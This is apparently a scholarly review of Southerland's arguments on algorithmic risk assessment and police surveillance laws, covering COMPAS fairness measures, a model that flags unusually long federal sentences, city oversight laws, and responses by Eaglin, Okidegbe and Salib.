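The figures of 500 and 300 also count rearrests, so some of the tool's "correct" flags may only predict police attention. This is why Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject the usual claim that a fairer tool must be less accurate. They argue that when the outcome is biased, predicting it less accurately may not be a real loss. They found that fairness constraints on the COMPAS data did not reduce accuracy about violent crime, which is the kind of accuracy they think matters.

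Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, tries to avoid the conflict by looking beyond the single decision. Green argues that reformers should ask what inequality made the groups' rates differ, and how badly the decision hurts the people it goes against. If a high score led to a ride to court instead of a jail cell, the gap between 40 and 17 percent would matter much less. This approach suits Southerland's aims, but an official who has to approve or reject a tool next month still needs a number to judge it by. The wrong-flag rate, limited to scores that can deprive someone of liberty, seems the best choice, provided that the rule also forbids the agency to equalise the groups' rates by flagging more people.

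### Scoring the judges

Southerland also suggests using algorithmic tools to detect bias among the people who run the system. In 2022, a team of statisticians and advocates built one for federal sentencing (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*). It used data on 57,080 sentences from 2016 and 2017 to predict which defendants would receive unusually long ones.

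Court records do not show which sentences were too long, so the team first had to work that out. They built a model from the factors that judges may lawfully consider, such as criminal history, the offence and the federal sentencing guidelines range. For each case, the model estimated the average sentence for cases with the same lawful factors and how widely those sentences varied. The variation matters because a gap of several years may be ordinary among very long sentences but extreme where similar defendants get a month. The team flagged a sentence as "especially lengthy" if the model placed it in the top 10 percent for such cases. The model explained about 89 percent of the variation in sentences that were not used to build it.

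A second model then predicted the flags from factors that should not affect a sentence. These included the defendant's race, gender and education, the judge's race and gender, the party of the president who appointed the judge, and the court's location. Its accuracy score was 0.64. Given one defendant who received an especially lengthy sentence and one who did not, the model assigns the first a higher risk 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

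The model's score of 0.64 counts as "good" by the field's standards, in the same category as COMPAS, but that rating reflects lenient standards as much as the model's performance. Defendants in the highest-risk fifth were about four times as likely to receive an especially lengthy sentence as those in the lowest fifth. But only 6 percent of all defendants received one. The rate in the highest fifth was about twice that, so nearly nine in ten people whom the model rated high risk did not receive an especially lengthy sentence.

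The model also compares sentences with current practice, so if every judge doubled every sentence, a retrained version would flag much the same cases. It also misses discrimination that happens before sentencing. Plea bargains settled 97 percent of federal cases in 2016, but the data contain no details of the bargaining. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that after a change in sentencing rules, more drug cases involved amounts just above the threshold for harsher treatment, especially when the defendants were black or Hispanic. Their first model counts the offence as a lawful factor, so it would treat the resulting longer sentences as justified.

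Horowitz, Lum and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms Have Potential To Reduce Sentencing Disparities*, suggest that defence lawyers could use such a tool to warn judges before sentencing. Prisoners could cite it when they ask for a reduced sentence, and a president could use it to draw up clemency lists. None of these uses requires proof of intent, which McCleskey could not provide, but they all depend on the goodwill of the officials involved. The team admits that the tool is undemocratic because its members chose the variables themselves, and asks anyone who objects on those grounds to object equally to tools that score defendants.

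People can use the same evidence of official bias to support different policies. Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed researchers, community organisations and public employees in the Chicago area about a crime prediction algorithm that its developers had used to reveal uneven police enforcement. The interviewees used this evidence to support policies that fit their own political aims. One such policy was to distribute patrols more equitably, which would reform the police but would not achieve Southerland's aim of moving money away from them.

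The same methods can also test a law. Inquest's *The Feature Is the Bug* argues that if the best available model predicts pretrial violence only weakly, a law that jails people based on such predictions can't rely on more accurate ones, whoever makes them. This is a stronger use of prediction than catching one biased judge, because the weak predictions would count against the law even if every judge were fair.

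### Stories and scores

Southerland's last recommendation is to emphasise "qualitative narratives over quantitative data" in pursuit of individualised justice. In These Times (2018) quotes a witness named Harrell, who testified that a risk algorithm "can't measure who you can become".

The difficulty is that someone has to listen to the story and decide how much weight to give it. Southerland himself says that the discretion of system actors is "infused with bias", and evidence from the federal courts supports him. The federal sentencing guidelines bound judges for nearly twenty years, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. According to Meyer and colleagues, the US Sentencing Commission reported in 2017 that black men received sentences 19.1 percent longer on average than similarly situated white men. Other researchers have found differences by gender, court district and the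 president who appointed the judge. Mandatory guidelines were not a clear remedy, since critics said they shifted power to prosecutors, who choose the charges.

*McCleskey* shows how an appeal to individual judgment can protect discrimination. The majority treated discretion as essential to criminal justice and required exceptionally clear proof before inferring that anyone had abused it. Each jury had heard about one defendant and one crime, and its verdict might have looked reasonable by itself, so the pattern became visible only when researchers counted the cases.

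Giving up the scores might not reduce accuracy much, at least with COMPAS. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put its accuracy at around 65 percent, about the same as predictions by people with no criminal justice expertise. According to Inquest, however, decades of research have shown that people are generally worse than algorithms at prediction. But a judge can't tell from even an accurate forecast how much mercy someone deserves, and a life story is better evidence for that.

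Southerland's proposal is therefore most convincing when combined with his plan to scrutinise officials. Defendants would tell judges about their lives, and outside researchers would use statistics to check whether judges gave similar stories similar weight. This would be expensive. A lawyer needs time to find relatives, employers and medical records, which a public defender with hundreds of clients does not have.

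### Whether to use the tools at all

The article sets conditions for using the tools and does not call for a ban, although Southerland thinks they could do "just as much, if not more, harm than good". He calls immediate abolition of the tools, or of the system around them, politically "unlikely", but does not argue that it would be wrong. More than 100 organisations, including the ACLU and the NAACP, had gone further in July 2018 by declaring their opposition to pretrial algorithms.

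Southerland hopes his recommendations will bring reformers closer to the "pragmatic abolitionist ethos", which aims to move money out of policing and prisons. He leaves open whether algorithmic tools will help achieve this. Only one of his practical proposals, the one for hot spots, directly redirects resources, and a court could adopt the others while still sending the same number of people to prison.

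The more strictly officials apply the burden of proof, the closer the article's proposal comes to a ban in practice. When groups have different rates of rearrest, no imperfect tool can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Few current tools could stay in use if designers had to rule out racial harm on every measure, but almost any tool might pass if designers could choose the measure themselves.

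## How scholars have used and answered the argument since 2021

Southerland himself extended the argument in a 2023 *UCLA Law Review* article on local laws that give residents a say over police surveillance technology, including cameras, drones, licence plate readers and predictive policing software. He asks whether people who want to abolish this technology can use laws that only regulate it.

### How community control laws work

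The ACLU began campaigning for these laws in 2016 under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance, and more than 20 jurisdictions have adopted a version. Under its model bill, a police department that wants a new technology must first publish an impact report and a use policy. The report explains how the technology works and how it might affect civil rights. The policy sets binding rules on when officers may use the technology, how long they may keep the data and who else may see it.

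The city council votes after a public debate, and may approve the technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the plan protects civil rights and the use will not have a disparate impact on any group. Technology that the police already own goes through the same review, and the police must stop using it if the council has not approved it within 180 days. The police department reports every year on how it uses the technology, and residents can sue over violations. An advisory committee guides the council and should include members of the groups that the government has watched most.

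The model bill comes close to two of Southerland's 2021 proposals: it requires an impact assessment, and it makes the department justify a tool by its effects before buying it. But cities adopted weaker versions. Southerland studied Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, and in three of them the main test is only whether benefits outweigh costs. None of the four cities requires the police to stop using a technology that the council has not yet approved.

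### What happened in four cities

Southerland chose these cities because they had advisory bodies like the one in the model bill. In a 2022 draft of the article, he credits the laws with making police technology more visible and sometimes stopping it. In 2020, for example, Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission was reviewing a crime analysis tool when it found that the software could also make predictions. The commission proposed a ban on predictive policing, and the city council adopted it the following January. The commission also opposed a $75,000 grant for cameras in Chinatown that would have shared footage with the police. The city spent the money on street lighting instead, a small example of the shift in spending that Southerland wants.

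Seattle's experience is harder to interpret. A public records request in 2020 revealed that police had acquired face recognition software from Clearview AI without the review required by law. Investigators blamed one officer, who received a reprimand. Campaigners used the incident to press for a ban, and King County, which includes Seattle, later barred its government from using such software. The law made the purchase a clear violation, but the review process had not discovered it. Southerland acknowledges that nobody can know what would have happened without the law.

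The advisory bodies' main weakness is that councils can ignore them. Seattle's licence plate readers scanned 37,000 plates in a single day. The city's working group asked the police to keep the data for 45 days instead of 90, but the council kept the 90-day limit and didn't have to give a reason. By September 2021, the council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none.

The working group's unpaid members also had too much to read. The policy documents for two uses of plate readers ran to 327 and 353 pages. One member, Michelle Merriweather of the Urban League, told Southerland that the process would be little more than a "rubber stamp" without the expertise of the ACLU's representative.

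Oakland's police didn't audit their license plate readers or report on them every year, as required. The commission checked the recorded uses itself and found only one case in which a reader had been instrumental in solving a crime. It recommended a two-year ban, and one of its members, Brian Hofer, sued the city. The police could keep using the readers while the case continued. San Francisco's police listed 44 surveillance technologies, but only two had an approved policy by early 2022. The police could keep using the rest during the review, so they had little reason to hurry.

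Southerland also argues that the process fails to reach the people the police watch most. In Seattle, an average of nine members of the public commented on each technology. The city's own review found that most participants were white and came from neighbourhoods with less reason to worry about surveillance. But black residents made up 11 percent of the commenters and 7 percent of the population, so the racial breakdown alone does not show that they were missing. The small number of commenters is stronger evidence for Southerland's claim, because so few people cannot represent a city.

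Southerland did not compare these cities with similar ones without such a law, so his research cannot measure how much surveillance the laws prevented. For example, a speaker at an Oakland hearing said that the police had used phone-tracking devices dozens of times in 2007 but only three times since the law took effect. The law may have caused that drop, but many other changes over those years could have too. Southerland finds "scant evidence" that the laws have been central to stopping surveillance technology, apart from bans on particular tools.

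### A stronger aim than in 2021

Some abolitionists think such laws do harm. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, argues that a review process creates a surveillance bureaucracy and leaves the system intact. Southerland accepts much of this criticism. He notes that the secret federal court that reviews requests for foreign intelligence surveillance approved 99.97 percent of them between 1979 and 2012. But he thinks campaigners can use a flawed law "as a ratchet", winning restrictions one at a time and using each dispute to recruit more people.

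San Diego is his best example. Campaigners there spent two years fighting a plan to put cameras on thousands of streetlights. They stopped it and won support for an oversight law, which the city had not finished enacting when Southerland wrote. Fiscal conservatives disliked the programme's $30 million, ten-year budget, liberals liked the idea of an independent advisory body, and more radical groups wanted advance warning of new technology. The campaign achieved something abolitionists wanted without needing most of these people to be abolitionists.

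Southerland would strengthen the laws by giving the community bodies paid staff and the power to veto a technology, and by replacing the cost-benefit test with a presumption against surveillance. He also suggests that public defender offices could oversee the police, because they know the technology from their cases and already oppose the police in court. He admits that these offices are overworked and have little power. Without more money from the city, this work would take time away from their clients.

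He also borrows the idea of resistance lawyering, working inside a system to obstruct it. Before the Civil War, lawyers who opposed slavery used proceedings under the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850 to resist the law itself. A public defender who objects to risk scores faces a milder version of their dilemma. Citing a favourable score may get a client released, as Southerland found in the Bronx, but it also helps to make scores a normal part of bail hearings. Because the lawyer's duty at the hearing is to the client, the campaign against the scores has to take place outside it.

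Southerland's aim for the technology is more ambitious in his later work than in the 2021 article, which only set conditions for using the tools. He now takes the need for abolition as given and hopes for "a world without technological tools of racial control". He also calls his earlier proposal to turn the tools on officials a step towards abolition, and stresses its condition that the people most harmed by the tools should be the ones to use them.

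His method is still gradual, and he admits its limits. In 2021 he complained that the tools produced "retail" reforms, and he now says the same about banning surveillance technologies one by one. His aim may have changed partly because his subject did. A police department can do without a drone, but a judge has to decide whether to release a defendant even when there is no risk score. The later article therefore does not show that he wants every court to abandon risk assessment immediately.

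### How others have cited the 2021 article

Scholars have cited the 2021 article for its account of biased data and its proposals, and as an example of criticism of prediction. Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms and Recidivism*, reviewed 126 legal and empirical papers on tools that predict reoffending. They list Southerland's article among 24 works with warnings about social bias in the tools' data, and among 11 with objections to judging individuals by group statistics. They also explain his term "digital profiling".

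Southerland's criticisms of the data were therefore widely shared. About 70 percent of the legal literature in the review focused on problems with the tools, and only eight legal studies discussed their benefits. But the critics relied heavily on the same few pieces of evidence, so their agreement does not settle who was right. Besides ProPublica's report, they often cited a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Scaria and colleagues report that a later replication found people did worse than the tools when rearrest was less common and nobody told them whether their earlier predictions had been correct.

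The review also calls Southerland's proposal to account for race in both the inputs and the outputs of the tools "radicalized", and describes his purpose as eradicating racial discrimination in the tools' predictions. This is closer to his 2018 goal, which he had given up by 2021.

Eaglin (2023), in *Racializing Algorithms*, cites Southerland among critics including Dorothy Roberts and Sean Hill. She credits them with connecting algorithmic tools to white supremacy and says they mainly emphasise the problems with prediction. This fairly describes Southerland's case against the tools but leaves out his proposals for using them. Eaglin presents her own argument as adding to this work, not as replying to Southerland.

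### Eaglin on racial assumptions

Eaglin argues that legal scholars usually respond to the tools' racial effects by proposing to fix or abolish the tools. Some think the country imprisons too many people and hope a good score could help judges imprison fewer. Others object that criminal law has become a way of governing poor and black people, and that scores extend it. In her view, both groups treat race as something that already exists and ask how a tool affects people of different races. She wants scholars to examine how law and technology help create racial categories and rank people by them.

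She gives the example of forced sterilisation. Its supporters justified it in the 1930s by a supposed need to purify the white race, and from the 1960s by the supposed social failings of black people. A scholar who studied only the practice would miss this change in the racial belief behind it, and so miss part of how it supported racial hierarchy.

Eaglin finds similar beliefs behind risk scores. Reformers often say that judges cannot overcome their prejudices without a machine, which makes racism seem like a fact of nature instead of something people create. When reformers present a score as a remedy for racism, its harms seem small or acceptable. Debates over whether a formula may include race also encourage people to think of race as fixed. Legislators could abolish the score but still hold these beliefs, and their next reform might depend on them too.

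Southerland would probably agree with much of this, because he also draws on critical race theory. He believes that racism is permanent, but he follows Bell in thinking that it lasts by adapting, and Eaglin herself calls it endemic to American society. His belief is therefore further from the first assumption she criticises than it may sound.

Southerland might resist Eaglin's argument when the question is how to correct a tool. A developer who wants to adjust for unequal policing of black and white people must first sort everyone by race, which could reinforce the idea that racial categories are fixed. Southerland would probably accept that risk if the correction kept people out of jail. Eaglin does not offer a rule for such cases and says that readers who want a legal fix may be dissatisfied. Her argument is more useful to legislators who are considering why they want risk scores than to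 judges who already have them.

### Okidegbe on knowledge and power

Ngozi Okidegbe puts more of the blame on developers' reliance on police and court records. She told Route Fifty that this reliance suggests the communities the records describe "have no knowledge to add". Developers may ask judges what would help them, but are much less likely to meet people in prison. According to Scaria and colleagues, she would replace these records with "community knowledge sources" and let the public help design the tools. She is also concerned that a group left out of the design has little influence over how courts treat its members before trial.

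Suppose a court's files show that a defendant missed two hearings. People who have missed hearings might tell the developer that notices often arrive late, or that the first bus reaches the courthouse after the morning session begins. The developer could then build a tool that identifies who needs a reminder or a lift, rather than who is likely to miss court. That tool would still need data on many past cases, which interviews cannot easily supply. Community knowledge seems better suited to choosing what a tool should predict than to replacing all its data.

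Southerland would have good reason to support Okidegbe's proposal, since he asked in 2018 for communities to help interpret the numbers. But his research in Seattle also shows that consultation can achieve little when officials can ignore the answers, so the proposal would need to give the public some authority over the final design. Even then, Southerland would probably object if the new tool still identified faults only in defendants and not in the courts.

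### Salib on shrinking the system

Peter Salib is much more hopeful about prediction. *Abolition by Algorithm* argues for using better algorithms to shrink prisons and policing, and gives an example of why a reformer might accept a tool that worsens racial disparity by a common measure. In the example, the number of prisoners falls from 1,000,000 to 100,000, but the black share rises from 33 to 40 percent, compared with 12 percent of the population.

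| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Black share of prisoners | 33% | 40% |
| Black prisoners | 330,000 | 40,000 |
| Black prisoners if the share matched the population | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| Excess | 210,000 | 28,000 |

The relative disparity grows. Before the change, a black person was about 3.6 times as likely to be in prison as someone who was not black, and afterwards about 4.9 times as likely. But there are 290,000 fewer black prisoners, and the number beyond what their share of the population would predict falls by 87 percent.

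Southerland's two main commitments would conflict here. He wants a much smaller prison system, which Salib's tool would produce, freeing money for schools and health care. But he would also make officials prove that a tool does not perpetuate racial harm. If they measured harm by the black share of prisoners, Salib's tool would fail because that share would rise. Keeping 290,000 more black people in prison to avoid that rise would defeat the purpose of Southerland's rule, so any test based on the rule should count the people harmed as well as compare racial groups.

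If the tool relied on police records, he could still object to how it chose the 100,000 people who remained. The public might also take the higher black share as proof that black people are more dangerous, especially if officials said the algorithm had released everyone who was safe. Eaglin's work gives reason to take that risk seriously, because such beliefs can shape later laws.

Salib's figures assume that the prison population falls by 90 percent, and the greater difficulty is getting officials to make such a large cut. Virginia's judges, for example, often refused to be lenient when their tool recommended it. A more accurate algorithm would not solve that problem unless the law also limited judges' power to overrule it. Southerland would then have to decide whether he trusted the algorithm more than the judges.
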